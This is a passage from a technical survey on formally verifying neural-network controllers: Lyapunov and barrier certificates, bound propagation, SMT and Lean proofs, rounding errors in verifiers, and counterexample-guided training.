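This work suits GPUs because every piece goes through the same matrix multiplications with different limits, and a GPU can do the same arithmetic on many sets of numbers at once. One backward pass takes about as long as computing a gradient. Li and colleagues say that α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands of pieces simultaneously, and they consider SMT solvers much less able to use this parallelism.

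### Why the number of pieces still explodes

Linear bounds need fewer boxes than intervals because, for smooth functions, their error shrinks with the square of a box's width, while interval error shrinks in proportion to the width. If the margin in V-dot is equally thin everywhere and intervals need boxes a hundredth as wide as the region, linear bounds would need boxes about a tenth as wide, ignoring constant factors. For n state variables, linear bounds would then need 10ⁿ boxes instead of 100ⁿ, which is a million instead of a trillion when n is six. With twelve state variables, however, even linear bounds would need a trillion boxes.

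Deciding whether a ReLU network's output can be zero or less somewhere in a box is NP-hard, and every known exact method takes exponential time in the worst case. A fast method would also solve many other problems that most computer scientists consider intractable.

A short construction proves this. It starts from 3-SAT, a standard NP-hard problem that asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r". The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. Its output F is a sum of two kinds of terms:

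- for each clause, a term such as max(0, 1 − p − q − (1 − r)), which is 1 if the values make the clause false and 0 if they make it true;
- for each variable p, the term max(0, p) − max(0, 2p − 1), which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between.

F is never negative, and it is zero exactly where the inputs are all 0 or 1 and satisfy every clause. Proving that F is positive on the whole box therefore proves that the clauses have no solution. Allowing the verifier a small tolerance would not make the problem easier, because F is at least 1 everywhere when there is no solution. The network needs only one hidden layer. The co-NP-completeness result of Yarbrough and colleagues shows that the Lyapunov conditions are not an easier special case.

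The construction needs many inputs, but most control systems in these studies have few state variables. In two dimensions, 64 first-layer neurons switch on and off along 64 lines, which cut the plane into at most 2,081 pieces, far fewer than the 2⁶⁴ combinations of 64 on-off choices. In six dimensions, the limit is about 83 million pieces. These limits are one reason to split the state space rather than the neurons, and α,β-CROWN usually splits the state space in control problems.

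### Stability proofs

*Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* applied α,β-CROWN to discrete-time Lyapunov conditions. The researchers trained each controller together with V, then used bisection to search for the largest level ρ they could prove, running the verifier at a level between one that had passed and one that had failed.

Some of the controllers received only partial measurements, so another network, an observer, estimated the state. The closed loop then includes both the true state and the estimation error, which doubles the number of dimensions.

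| Task | Dimensions | Verification time |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, full state measured | 2 | 33 seconds |
| Pendulum, only the angle measured | 4 | 94 seconds |
| Quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, full state measured | 6 | 1.1 hours |
| Quadrotor with a lidar sensor | 8 | 8.9 hours |

The networks and tasks differ, so the differences in time can't be attributed to dimension alone. The researchers still list dimension as a remaining limit of their method. They proved full stability, meaning that in the model every motion that starts in the certified region converges to the target.

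Researchers compared α,β-CROWN with a verifier based on mixed-integer programming. The mixed-integer verifier represents each ReLU with a binary variable and requires piecewise linear dynamics. Both verifiers checked the same networks, which another group had trained. On a pendulum, α,β-CROWN took 11.3 seconds, mostly to start up, and the mixed-integer verifier took 7.8. On a cart with a pole, which has four state variables, α,β-CROWN took 129 seconds and the mixed-integer verifier took 448.

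The largest gap, 217 seconds against 1,935, was for an aircraft model with six state variables, but neither time is for a complete proof. The researchers found that the other group's program had skipped parts of the box, so they timed both verifiers on the same incomplete set of regions to keep the comparison fair. The corrected program failed on this system.

### Barrier functions and a comparison with dReal

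Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, ran linear bounds and dReal on identical networks. The networks were control barrier functions with tanh activations, for systems with two to four state variables. A control barrier function B is negative at every unsafe state, and wherever B ≥ 0, some permitted input must make

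B-dot + B ≥ 0.

With such inputs, B is always at least e^(−t) times its starting value, so B stays positive along any motion that starts where it is positive.

The program divides the state space into triangles or their higher-dimensional equivalents. On each one, it computes linear bounds on B, its gradient and the dynamics, and combines them with McCormick planes. It bounds the dynamics using a Taylor expansion with a guaranteed error bound. A linear function on a triangle takes its extreme values at the corners, so the program checks only those. If the bounds neither prove nor refute the condition, it splits the triangle along its longest edge. Most splits occurred where B or the left side of the condition was close to zero.

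| Neurons per hidden layer | Regions examined | Linear bounds | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.7 seconds | 635 seconds |
| 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.8 seconds | 1,820 seconds |
| 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25 seconds | timed out |
| 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 145 seconds | timed out |
| 64, 64, 8 | 4,608 | 5.9 seconds | no result given |
| 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 2,147 seconds | no result given |

On the two problems that both methods solved, linear bounds were more than 300 times faster. Some of this advantage comes from the GPU, though it was a modest GTX 1060. The comparison covers only small systems, but its networks are much larger than the limit of two layers of 30 neurons that Liu and colleagues recommended for dReal. One network, with layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons, has about 66,000 parameters.

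That network took about 16 milliseconds per region, versus about 1 millisecond for the network in the row above it, yet it needed fewer regions. Each region takes longer to check with a larger network, but the number of regions depends more on the system and on how thin the margin is. In the hardest case, the program examined about 1,400 regions per second. A trillion regions would take more than 20 years at that speed, so a faster GPU alone would not make twelve-dimensional problems easy.

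Like the proofs for control Lyapunov functions, this result shows that suitable inputs exist, but not that a particular learned controller chooses them. It also does not show that the system converges to a target.

### Reaching a goal in a fixed number of steps

In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) use their program CLIPPER to prove a different property. The program checks that every motion from a set of initial states reaches a goal set within T steps and avoids the unsafe states along the way. The proof needs no Lyapunov function or barrier.

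The simplest way to bound the states over several steps is to enclose the possible states after each step in a box and start the next step from that box. This repeats the dependency problem at every step, because each new box discards the relations between the coordinates and between successive states. When the bounds are too loose, CLIPPER links the steps into one long chain and carries linear bounds back to the initial state. It can split a neuron or the state at any step. In two tests with 96 pieces each, splitting at intermediate steps made the final set of possible states 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the initial states.

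Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on 12 problems from a 2025 competition. The required property was true in eight of them, and CLIPPER proved it in six. These included a cruise-control problem with six state variables and 50 steps, which took 0.5 seconds, and a navigation problem with four state variables and 30 steps, which took 865 seconds. The property was false in the other four, and CLIPPER computed the sets of reachable states for these.

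Two mixed-integer solvers handled only four of the 12 problems and were between 3.5 and 1,000 times slower on those. CORA, a program that encloses the states in more flexible shapes than boxes, was faster than CLIPPER on three of the six problems that CLIPPER proved. None of the programs proved the two remaining properties. One concerned a quadrotor with 12 state variables, but the other concerned a spacecraft docking problem with only four, so properties of low-dimensional systems can also be hard to prove.

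A proof of this kind covers only T steps of a discretised model, so it does not prove stability. A system that reaches the goal set at step 50 may leave it at step 51. An engineer can close this gap if the goal set lies inside a region of attraction proven with a Lyapunov function for the same model. Every motion then reaches the goal set and converges to the target from there.

### Using the constraints

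Plain bound propagation tests each part of a condition separately, which can force unnecessary splits. Suppose V-dot must be negative only where V ≤ c₂, and a box contains states on both sides of that level. V-dot may be positive at some states where V > c₂, which the condition allows. The program can then prove neither V > c₂ nor V-dot < 0 for the whole box, so it has to split the box.

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GEAR*, show how to combine the parts in a solver for general optimisation problems. GEAR adds multiples of the constraints to the function it is bounding. For the decrease condition, the same idea would mean looking for a number λ ≥ 0 such that

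V-dot + λ(c₂ − V) < 0 throughout the box.

Wherever V ≤ c₂, the added term is zero or positive, so V-dot must be negative there. One linear bound on the combined expression can therefore verify a box that neither of the separate bounds could verify.

Zhou and colleagues tested GEAR on 505 problems with a limit of three minutes each. In 421 cases, it found a solution and proved it was the best to within a small tolerance. Gurobi, the strongest of the six other global solvers they tested, did so in 401. At one stage of GEAR's development, using the constraints both to compute bounds and to shrink the boxes raised its count from 269 to 366. Later improvements raised it to 421.

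GEAR solved 16 problems that the other solvers missed. All 16 contain exponentials, logarithms or trigonometric functions. Sines and exponentials are also common in the equations of controlled systems. GEAR solved no problem with more than 1,000 variables, and the conventional solvers did better on large structured models because they compute tighter bounds for each box. The tests used general optimisation problems, so they do not show how much time the technique would save on a stability certificate.

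## Where a verifier's verdict falls short of the exact claim

In the box [−0.1, 0.1]² around the target of the running example, the learned controller agrees with the intended one, so V-dot = −2x₁² − 2x₂². Interval arithmetic bounds V-dot between −0.04 and 0. The decrease condition requires V-dot to be below zero at every state except the origin, which an upper bound of 0 does not prove.

Neither splitting the box nor tightening the bounds helps. However small the pieces are, at least one contains the origin, where V-dot reaches its maximum of 0, so no sound upper bound for that piece can be below 0.

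Solvers that use exact algebra can avoid the problem because they can treat "x is not the origin" as an ordinary constraint. Cao and colleagues list earlier stability proofs in which Z3 covered every state of a region except the target itself. Most of the dReal proofs they list left out a ball around the target with a radius between 0.01 and 0.4.

### What the usual remedies prove

If a ball of radius 0.1 around the equilibrium is left out, V-dot is at most −0.02 in the rest of this box, which is enough margin for a verifier to finish the proof. The proof then shows that every motion starting in a suitable sublevel set reaches the ball within a bounded time, which is weaker than convergence. It does not cover what happens inside the ball, so the motion may circle there forever, settle at another equilibrium, or leave and come back.

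A motion that enters the excluded ball may also travel further than the ball's size suggests. After it enters, V can never exceed its largest value in the ball, so the motion stays in the sublevel set for that value, provided this set lies in the region. That set is the ball itself when V = x₁² + x₂², but it can be much longer than the ball for other choices of V. If V = x₁² + 100x₂² and the ball has radius 0.1, the largest value is 1, and the set V ≤ 1 extends to x₁ = 1, ten times the ball's radius. An engineer can avoid this by excluding a sublevel set of V instead of a ball.

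The ball of radius 0.4 on Cao and colleagues' list is for an inverted pendulum with a tanh controller, in a region of radius 4. An angle of 0.4 radians is 23 degrees, so the proof does not rule out a pendulum that keeps swaying by that much forever.

Excluding a ball around the target can also hide an error. Training rarely makes a network's output exactly right at the target. Suppose u₁ = −x₁ + 0.0001. The closed loop then rests at x₁ = 0.0001 instead of the origin, and V-dot is positive between the two points, peaking at 5 billionths. The exact decrease condition is therefore false, although few engineers would object to an error this small. A designer can remove the offset by subtracting the network's error at the target from its output everywhere.

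Another remedy keeps the whole region but accepts any V-dot below a small positive tolerance τ. On its own, this proves very little. V may rise at a rate of up to τ for as long as the system runs, so the condition doesn't even keep the motion in the region. A tolerance is more useful together with a decay rate:

V-dot ≤ −κV + τ.

V then falls whenever it is above τ/κ, so it eventually stays below any level higher than τ/κ. With κ = 1 and τ = 0.0001, motions that start close enough to the target in the running example end up within about 0.01 of it. A verifier can prove this condition without excluding any states, because V-dot + V − τ equals −V − τ, which is at most −0.0001 even at the origin. Convergence to a small set may be enough for an engineer, for instance if the sensors can't distinguish between states in that set.

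### Closing the hole

To prove convergence to the target itself, the engineer needs an argument that covers nearby states. Near the target, a smooth closed loop is almost linear. If the linear model is stable, the engineer can find a quadratic Lyapunov function for it by solving linear equations. The difference between the true system and the linear model shrinks faster than V-dot does as the state approaches the target.

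A hanging pendulum with friction shows the steps. Let θ be its angle and ω its angular speed, with θ-dot = ω and ω-dot = −sin θ − ω. Replacing sin θ with θ gives the linear model, and the linear equations then give

V₀ = 1.5θ² + θω + ω².

In the linear model, V₀-dot is exactly −(θ² + ω²). The true pendulum adds the term (θ + 2ω)(θ − sin θ). Let r be the distance from the target. Since θ − sin θ is at most |θ|³/6 in size, the added term is at most 0.38r⁴, so

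V₀-dot ≤ −r²(1 − 0.38r²).

The expression in brackets is positive for r up to 1.6, so V₀ decreases at every state within that distance except the target.

The proof works because V₀-dot divided by r² stays close to −1 even as V₀-dot itself approaches zero at the target, and a program can establish that with rounded numbers. The verifier's main proof then only has to show that every motion enters a sublevel set of V₀ that fits inside the ball of radius 1.6. LyZNet combines the two parts this way, using nested sets.

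This argument doesn't always apply. If a kink in a ReLU network passes through the target, the closed loop may have no single linear model there, and the engineer has to examine every linear piece that touches the target. The linear model may also be only marginally stable, in which case it doesn't determine whether the closed loop is stable near the target. The running example has neither problem, because its controller is exactly linear within 0.45 of the target and V itself closes the hole.

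### LLM2Cert and the exact conditions

Cao and colleagues tested how much existing proofs depend on such relaxations. They collected 233 entries from earlier work, removed duplicates, close variants and systems that were simpler than they looked, and kept 80. They added 11 extended versions of known systems and 14 new systems with five to ten state variables. For all 105 systems, they required the original conditions to be proved without excluding a region around the target or replacing sines with polynomials, and they did not count a "delta-sat" verdict as success.

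The program LLM2Cert uses a language model to propose formulas for the certificate and, if the system needs one, the controller. If a candidate passes a sampled test, the program formally verifies it by sending each condition to either SMT solvers or the proof assistant Lean. Conditions that the solvers do not settle then go to Lean. When a candidate fails, the language model receives the counterexample or error messages and proposes another, with a limit of five candidates and 40 minutes per system.

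LLM2Cert proved certificates for 81 of the 105 systems, including 66 of the 80 from the literature and 8 of the 14 new ones. It proved 57 with only the SMT solvers and 60 with only Lean.

The researchers also ran five existing programs on the systems each could handle, 51 in total. By their own standards, these programs proved certificates for 19 systems. Under the exact conditions, 11 of the 19 were still proven.

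| Existing method | Systems tried | Proven by its own standard | Still proven under exact conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial certificates, checked with Z3 | 8 | 0 | none to check |
| Neural certificates, checked with SMT solvers (FOSSIL 2.0) | 49 | 8 | 5 |
| Neural barriers, checked with linear bounds | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Formulas found by reinforcement learning, checked with dReal | 7 | 1 | 0 |
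| Learned polynomials, checked by sum-of-squares optimisation (SynNLF) | 8 | 7 | 3 |

The rows add up to more than the totals because some systems appear in more than one row. The other eight certificates are unproven, but not necessarily false. For four of them the solver returned "delta-sat", and the other four, all from SynNLF, failed a stricter numerical recheck. All four neural barriers passed, probably because barrier conditions do not force the margin to zero at any particular state, so their proofs do not need to exclude a region of states.

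LLM2Cert proved certificates for 40 of the 51 systems but missed two systems that the older programs had handled. Its certificates are short symbolic formulas, not neural networks. In this comparison, all the exact proofs of neural certificates come from FOSSIL 2.0 and the linear-bound method, at most nine in total.

### What a proof assistant adds

In a proof assistant, a person or a program writes out a proof in full detail, and a small program called the kernel checks every step against the rules of logic. The proof can come from any method, however unreliable, because the kernel rejects faulty proofs. In LLM2Cert, a language model writes the proof but cannot change the theorem. LLM2Cert also rejects proofs that contain placeholders or assume additional axioms.

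The barrier B = 1 − x₁² − x₂² from Cao and colleagues' two-dimensional safety problem shows what such a proof looks like. One of its conditions, which they label O₄, requires B to rise at every point of the circle B = 0. With the proposed controller,

B-dot = 2x₁²/(1 + x₁²) + 2x₂²/(1 + x₂²) + (0.2x₁² − 1.4)x₁x₂ + 0.4(1 + cos x₁)x₂².

On the circle, x₁² + x₂² = 1. The Lean proof bounds the terms separately:

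- Both denominators are at most 2, so the first two terms add up to at least x₁² + x₂², which is 1.
- The product x₁x₂ is at most 0.5 in size and the factor in front of it at most 1.4, so the third term is at least −0.7.
- The cosine is never below −1, so the last term is never negative.

B-dot is therefore at least 0.3 on the whole circle. The language model needed three attempts. It misnamed a known lemma in the first and used the wrong syntax to apply a lemma in the second.

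This is the cosine condition that no SMT solver settled. dReal could not accept it without finite limits on the variables. Both coordinates lie between −1 and 1 everywhere on the circle, so dReal could have accepted the query with those limits added. The margin of 0.3 is also 300 times the tolerance that Cao and colleagues used. Lean's advantage on O₄ is therefore partly due to how they posed the question to the solvers.

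They compared the two kinds of tool on the 81 proven certificates, with 15 minutes for each condition.

| | SMT solvers alone | Lean alone |
|---|---|---|
| All certificates | 59 of 81 | 64 of 81 |
| Polynomial systems | 41 of 41 | 30 of 41 |
| Systems with other functions | 18 of 40 | 34 of 40 |
| Mean time per proven certificate | 3.7 seconds | 579 seconds |

Lean proved 21 of the 22 certificates that the SMT solvers missed. The comparison overstates how well both tools perform because it includes only certificates that the combined method had already proven.

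In the original run, the SMT solvers settled 253 of the 296 conditions and Lean settled the other 43. Most of the guarantees therefore depend on the solvers' code as well as on Lean's kernel. Three of the 43 had no SMT version. They require V to grow without limit in every direction, which is part of proving stability over the entire state space.

The language model repaired more proofs when it received more detailed feedback. Cao and colleagues reran the repair step with three kinds of feedback on 26 conditions for which the model's first Lean proof had failed. The model repaired 1 of the 26 proofs when it was told only that the proof had failed, 17 when it was given Lean's raw error messages, and 21 when it was given sorted messages and suggested lemmas.

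A neural certificate with thousands of weights is unlikely to have a proof as short as the one for O₄, so Lean would probably have to check a long calculation instead. Cao and colleagues point to recent work of this kind, including TorchLean (2026), which formalises neural networks in Lean, and to machine-checked bounds for learned controllers. A proof assistant can check the boxes and bounds that a bound-propagation program records, as it can with dReal's list of discarded boxes, so the engineer no longer has to trust that program.

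### False certificates from sum-of-squares solvers

Convex optimisation is a common way to find polynomial certificates, and its solvers return approximate answers. The method relies on the fact that a sum of squares is never negative. Roux (2022), in *A Reflexive Tactic for Polynomial Positivity using Numerical Solvers and Floating-Point Computations*, gives the example

2x⁴ + 2x³y − x²y² + 5y⁴ = ½(2x² − 3y² + xy)² + ½(y² + 3xy)².

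A program looks for such a sum by writing the polynomial p as zᵀQz, where z is a list of products of the variables (here x², y² and xy) and Q is a symmetric matrix of unknown numbers. If the program finds values that make Q positive semidefinite, meaning that zᵀQz is never negative whatever numbers z contains, then p is a sum of squares. The coefficients of V can also be unknowns in this search, so one run can produce both a Lyapunov function and an apparent proof that it meets the required conditions.

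The solver stops when the coefficients of zᵀQz match those of p closely enough, typically to about eight decimal places, so the matrix Q it returns only proves that a polynomial close to p is nonnegative.

Roux shows that the result can be badly wrong. In one example, a short program starts with (x₁, x₂) within 1.5 of the origin. At every step it replaces x₁ with x₁x₂, and then x₂ with minus the new x₁. A solver proposed the following function as one that stays positive throughout:

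p = 1 + 2.46(x₁² + x₂²) − 2.46x₁²x₂² − 0.0000005(x₁⁴ + x₂⁴).

This is a discrete-time barrier, and it is false. From (1.06, 1.06), the program moves to about (1.12, −1.12), (−1.26, 1.26) and then (−1.59, 1.59), where p is about −2.4. The solver gave no warning. Roux also found that a degree-six polynomial that Adjé, Garoche and Magron published in 2015 as an invariant for another program is not an invariant.

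Sogokon, Mitsch and colleagues (2020), in *Pegasus*, give a similar warning for continuous time. Their solver produced a barrier that looked correct in a plot of the area around the initial and unsafe states, but a plot of a larger area showed motions crossing it in the wrong direction.

The program Pegasus treats a solver's answer as a guess, so it rounds the coefficients to exact fractions and checks the conditions again with exact algebra. KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software with physical motion, then checks the result independently from a small set of axioms, so a mistake in Pegasus can waste time but cannot cause KeYmaera X to accept a false invariant.

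The exact algebra can be very slow for systems with many variables, but in practice checking invariants usually took less time than finding them. This was true on a set of 150 problems, where Pegasus searched for invariants and KeYmaera X checked them.

### Validating an approximate solution

Exact fractions can become extremely long in the course of a calculation. Martin-Dorel and Roux (2017), in *A Reflexive Tactic for Polynomial Positivity using Numerical Solvers and Floating-Point Computations*, instead keep the solver's rounded matrix and prove that its errors are too small to matter:

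1. Calculate δ, a limit on the difference between any coefficient of p and the corresponding coefficient of zᵀQz.
2. Then p equals zᵀ(Q + E)z exactly, for some matrix E whose entries are at most δ in size.
3. Subtract sδ from every diagonal entry of Q, where s is the number of rows. If the resulting matrix is positive semidefinite, so is Q + E, because E can lower zᵀQz by at most sδ|z|².

With δ around 10⁻⁸ and a matrix of a thousand rows, the amount to subtract is about 10⁻⁵. The Cholesky decomposition that tests for positive semidefiniteness also uses rounded arithmetic. A theorem bounds the effect of this rounding below 10⁻¹⁰ for typical matrices of this size, so subtracting slightly more accounts for it.

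Martin-Dorel and Roux proved the whole method correct in the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq. The Cholesky theorem alone, whose proof takes six pages on paper, needed 5,100 lines of code. *Numerical Computations and Proofs from Proof-Assistants to Aerospace Applications* (Roux, 2025) gives an example in which the method took 0.46 seconds to prove that a three-variable polynomial more than 80 lines long is never negative.

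The check succeeds only if the smallest eigenvalue of Q is above zero by some margin, and solvers often return matrices with no margin. The sum of squares above comes from the matrix with rows (2, −3, 1), (−3, 5, 0) and (1, 0, 5), which has an eigenvalue of zero, so subtracting any positive amount from its diagonal makes the test fail. But other matrices give the same polynomial and do have a margin. Replacing −3 with −2 in both places and the last 5 with 3 leaves p unchanged, because the changes cancel in the x²y² term, and raises the smallest eigenvalue to 0.65. Roux therefore has the solver look for a matrix with the required margin from the start.

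Q can have a margin even when p itself reaches zero, which solves the problem at the target for polynomial systems. With the intended controller, −V-dot = 2x₁² + 2x₂². If z contains the constant 1 as well as x₁ and x₂, then Q has a zero eigenvalue and the check fails. If z contains only x₁ and x₂, then Q is twice the identity matrix, so its margin is 2 and the check proves that V-dot is negative at every state except the origin. Leaving out the constant has the same effect here as dividing by r² did for the pendulum.

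### Rounding in neural network verifiers

Neural network verifiers also calculate with rounded numbers, and many do not account for all of the rounding. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) shows how to exploit this in MIPVerify, a mixed-integer verifier that is supposed to either prove a property or return a counterexample. The property was that an image classifier gives the same answer for every image within a small distance of the original.

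Jia and Rinard darkened an image until MIPVerify could only just prove the property. They then used MIPVerify to find the nearby image that came closest to changing the classifier's answer. They changed this image randomly, by at most 0.0000002 per pixel each time on a scale from 0 to 1, until the running classifier gave a different answer.

One test used 32 images from each of two datasets and five ways of running each network, for a total of 320 cases. In 82 of them, it found an image that MIPVerify had declared impossible. Winograd convolution, a fast method of calculation with larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82.

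The attack did not work on CROWN, because its looser bounds could not prove the property for any of the darkened images. Loose bounds leave a gap that usually covers rounding errors, but nothing guarantees the gap is large enough. Jia and Rinard succeeded against CROWN too when they could choose the network's weights as well as the image.

The attacks were on image classifiers, but a Lyapunov function has a thin margin near its target even without an attack. At a distance of 0.0001 from the target in the running example, V-dot is −0.00000002. A single-precision calculation with intermediate values around 1 can easily be wrong by more than that.

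### The proven network and the deployed network

A verifier can account for all of its own rounding and still prove a claim about a different network from the one deployed. Its proof usually assumes that the network computes in exact arithmetic, whereas the deployed network rounds after every operation. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows that the two can behave completely differently.

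The result of a rounded sum depends on the order of the additions. In double precision, 2⁵³ + 1 rounds to 2⁵³, so 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. The order can vary with the processor, the software library and the number of inputs processed at once. The result also depends on the precision, so 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 in single precision and 1 in double.

Szász and colleagues built neurons that calculate sums like these and used them as hidden switches in a classifier of handwritten digits. The classifier was right 98.11% of the time with the switch in one position and 0.11% of the time with it in the other. The switch's position depends only on where and how the network runs, not on the input image.

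They then tested eight verifiers, some in several configurations, on four kinds of switch, one that reacts to precision and three that react to the order of addition. Every verifier missed the precision switch and the most obscure of the other three. All eight detected the easiest switch, and four detected the one of medium difficulty. β-CROWN, on which the α,β-CROWN proofs of stability build, detected only the easiest switch in both single and double precision.

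The most obscure switch did not flip in any of the eight combinations of hardware, software and batch size that Szász and colleagues tried, but the precision switch flipped exactly as designed. All of these networks were built to deceive a verifier, so the tests do not show how often an ordinary trained controller would behave differently from what was proved about it. The results matter most to someone verifying a network from an untrusted source.

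More accurate arithmetic in the verifier would not help, because the deployed network would still round. A Lean proof about real numbers has the same limitation. Szász and colleagues note that if the deployed network always performs its operations in the same known order and precision, interval arithmetic that follows that order gives correct bounds on its actual output. A small controller on a single processor could be set up this way. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting weights and activations to multiples of fixed step sizes, so that the software can round away any numerical error after each operation.

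A certificate can also include an allowance for rounding. Suppose the engineer knows that rounding in the controller changes the velocity of the closed loop by at most η. The change can raise V-dot by at most η times the length of the gradient, so it is enough to prove

V-dot + η|∇V| < 0.

With the intended controller, the left side is −2r² + 2ηr at distance r from the target, which is negative whenever r > η. If η is one millionth, the proof works everywhere except within a millionth of the target, and it shows that the deployed system ends up in that ball. The same allowance can cover errors in the model of the plant, which are usually much larger.

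η has to come from an analysis of the network as it actually runs. For a controller with a hidden switch, a correct η would be as large as the switch's effect on the motion. If that effect were large, the inequality would fail over much of the region, so the engineer would not get a proof.

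## Training a controller and certificate that can be proven

A verifier may fail to prove a certificate because the certificate is false or because the verifier's bounds are too loose. Either way, the engineer usually needs a different network. The engineer can retrain on the states where the proof failed, or build the verifier's bounds into training so that a network that trains successfully is already proven.

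### The counterexample-guided loop

The more common method alternates between training and proof:

1. Sample states from the region, and train the controller and V until the conditions hold at every sample.
2. Send both networks to a verifier.
3. If the verifier proves the conditions, stop.
4. If it returns a counterexample, add that state, and often some states near it, to the training data.
5. Retrain from the current weights and return to step 2.

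Computer scientists first used this loop, called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, to generate programs. *Neural Lyapunov Control* (Chang, Roohi and Gao, 2019) used it to train a controller and V together, with dReal as the verifier. Training started from a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard linear controller. *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks* (2020) trained only V, for systems with fixed dynamics, and verified it with Z3.

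The loop is as sound as its verifier, because training affects only which candidates the verifier checks. But the verifier also affects training. *Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar and colleagues, 2026) notes that spurious counterexamples from solvers such as dReal can add training rounds.

### Why the loop may never end

Retraining can move a fault instead of removing it. In the running example, suppose the verifier returns the counterexample c = (0.5, 0), where V-dot is +0.5. If retraining shifts the faulty cube by 0.03 along the first axis, V-dot at c falls to −0.1. The network then passes at every state in its training data, but V-dot is still about +0.5 at the cube's new centre. The next counterexample will be close to the last one, and the next repair can shift the cube again.

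Grande, Peruffo and colleagues (2023) reported this kind of repetition in *Augmented Neural Lyapunov Control*. Successive solver calls sometimes returned similar counterexamples, which added little information and could deadlock the loop. They added a check that takes less computation than the solver. It evaluates the conditions on a grid of states and collects violations from across the region, and the solver runs only when this check finds none. Their method also removed the need to start from an LQR controller.

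The loop can also get stuck on a true certificate. Preciado (2026) studied this with contraction metrics in *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification*. A contraction metric proves that neighbouring motions approach each other. It assigns each state x a positive definite matrix M(x) that defines distances near x. Verifying the metric means proving that another matrix, computed from M and the dynamics, has no positive eigenvalue anywhere in the region.

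Preciado's verifier uses a grid and a Lipschitz constant L, so it requires a margin of L times the covering distance at every grid point. Training stops correcting the metric once the margin reaches 0.05. If the verifier requires a larger margin, it rejects the metric. But the training loss is already zero at every state the verifier can return, so retraining on those states does not change the metric.

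In two dimensions, with a grid of 121 × 121 points, this happened in 19 of 20 runs. Preciado then raised the training margin to 1.3 times the margin last needed for verification. The retrained metrics varied more steeply, which raised L and therefore the required margin, and all 20 runs failed. In one run, L grew by a factor of almost ten million.

Giving the verifier a finer grid, rather than changing the training rule, solved the problem. For a typical L of about 9, the required margin falls from 0.2 on the coarse grid to 0.012 on a grid of 2001 × 2001 points. On the finer grid, the loop succeeded in all 20 runs with the fixed margin and in 19 with the adjusted one.

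Preciado also proved that the loop ends under ideal conditions. Suppose some metric in the chosen family has enough margin everywhere, and training always finds one with enough margin at all the states collected so far. Each rejection then adds a new grid point, so the loop ends after at most as many rounds as there are grid points, which is about four million for the finer grid. This guarantee does not extend to neural network training, because gradient descent may fail to fit the collected states even when a solution exists.

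### Two-stage training

Counterexamples are most useful when the controller already nearly works, so Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) spend most of their effort on the starting point for counterexample training in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*. They train V to approximate the solution of Zubov's equation. That solution reaches 1 at the edge of the region of attraction, so V also gives an estimate of the region as training proceeds.

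The first stage draws some training states from inside the estimated region and others from where V is close to 1. Uniform samples would rarely land inside, because the final region for the cart-pole fills less than 1% of its training box. The training procedure also simulates motions from the estimated region and extends the box to include the farthest states that the converging motions reach. The cart-pole's box grew 9 to 33 times wider, depending on the coordinate.

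The second stage is a loop that finds counterexamples by gradient search instead of with a verifier. The verifier, α,β-CROWN, runs after training and has to prove that V decreases in the band between two levels, c₁ and c₂. If it finds a counterexample near one of these levels, it moves that level to exclude the counterexample and continues. The pieces it has already proven remain valid because the new band lies inside the old one.

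| System | State variables | Volume of region | Largest volume from earlier methods | Training time | Proof time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 58 | 20 | 23 minutes | 4 seconds |
| Pendulum with a strong motor | 2 | 2,947 | 488 | 51 minutes | 4 seconds |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 306 | 0.93 | 2.1 hours | 21 hours |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 6.6 million, tested only | 45 | 4.9 hours | no full proof |

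dReal took almost 11 hours on the Van der Pol certificate and returned no answer for the cart-pole. For the quadrotor, α,β-CROWN spent 58 hours proving that motions that start where V ≤ 0.2 stay there. That is a much weaker result than convergence from the whole region. The earlier methods also worked in discrete time and in fixed training boxes, which explains part of the difference in volume.

Li and colleagues tested each training stage separately on the cart-pole and the quadrotor. Controllers trained with only the counterexample stage never passed even a test with simulated trajectories. Controllers trained with only the first stage passed that test every time, but gradient search still found violations. For the cart-pole, α,β-CROWN could prove the certificate only when training used both stages.

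Preciado found less benefit from counterexamples on a model of two coupled power generators. Training with counterexamples and training on a fixed set of samples both succeeded in all 20 runs in the smallest of three regions and failed every time in the two larger ones. With eight times as many boxes, the verifier proved two more of the metrics trained with counterexamples and none of the others.

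### Training on guaranteed bounds

Instead of penalising violations at sampled states, training can penalise the verifier's bound on each box. For the decrease condition, the loss is

Σ (over all boxes) of max(0, U + ε),

where U is a guaranteed upper bound on V-dot over the box and ε is a small positive margin. If the loss is zero, U is at most −ε on every box, so V decreases at every state the boxes cover. No separate proof is needed, provided that the bounds also account for rounding.

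Gradient descent can reduce this loss because bound propagation is a sequence of additions, multiplications and comparisons involving the network's weights. The program can therefore calculate how each bound changes with each weight, just as it does for an ordinary output.

The running example shows how this works. Let the additional term in the controller peak at h instead of 1, and let training adjust h. On the square [0.45, 0.55] × [−0.05, 0.05], interval arithmetic gives

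V-dot ≤ 1.1h − 0.405.

At h = 1 the bound is 0.695, so gradient descent lowers h. Once h is below about 0.37, the bound is negative, which proves the condition on the whole square, although training has not evaluated V-dot at any state.

V-dot is negative on the square for every h below 0.5, so training on interval bounds excludes valid controllers with h between 0.37 and 0.5. The linear bounds from the earlier calculation would allow h up to 0.44, and smaller boxes would bring both limits closer to 0.5.

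### Systems with random disturbances

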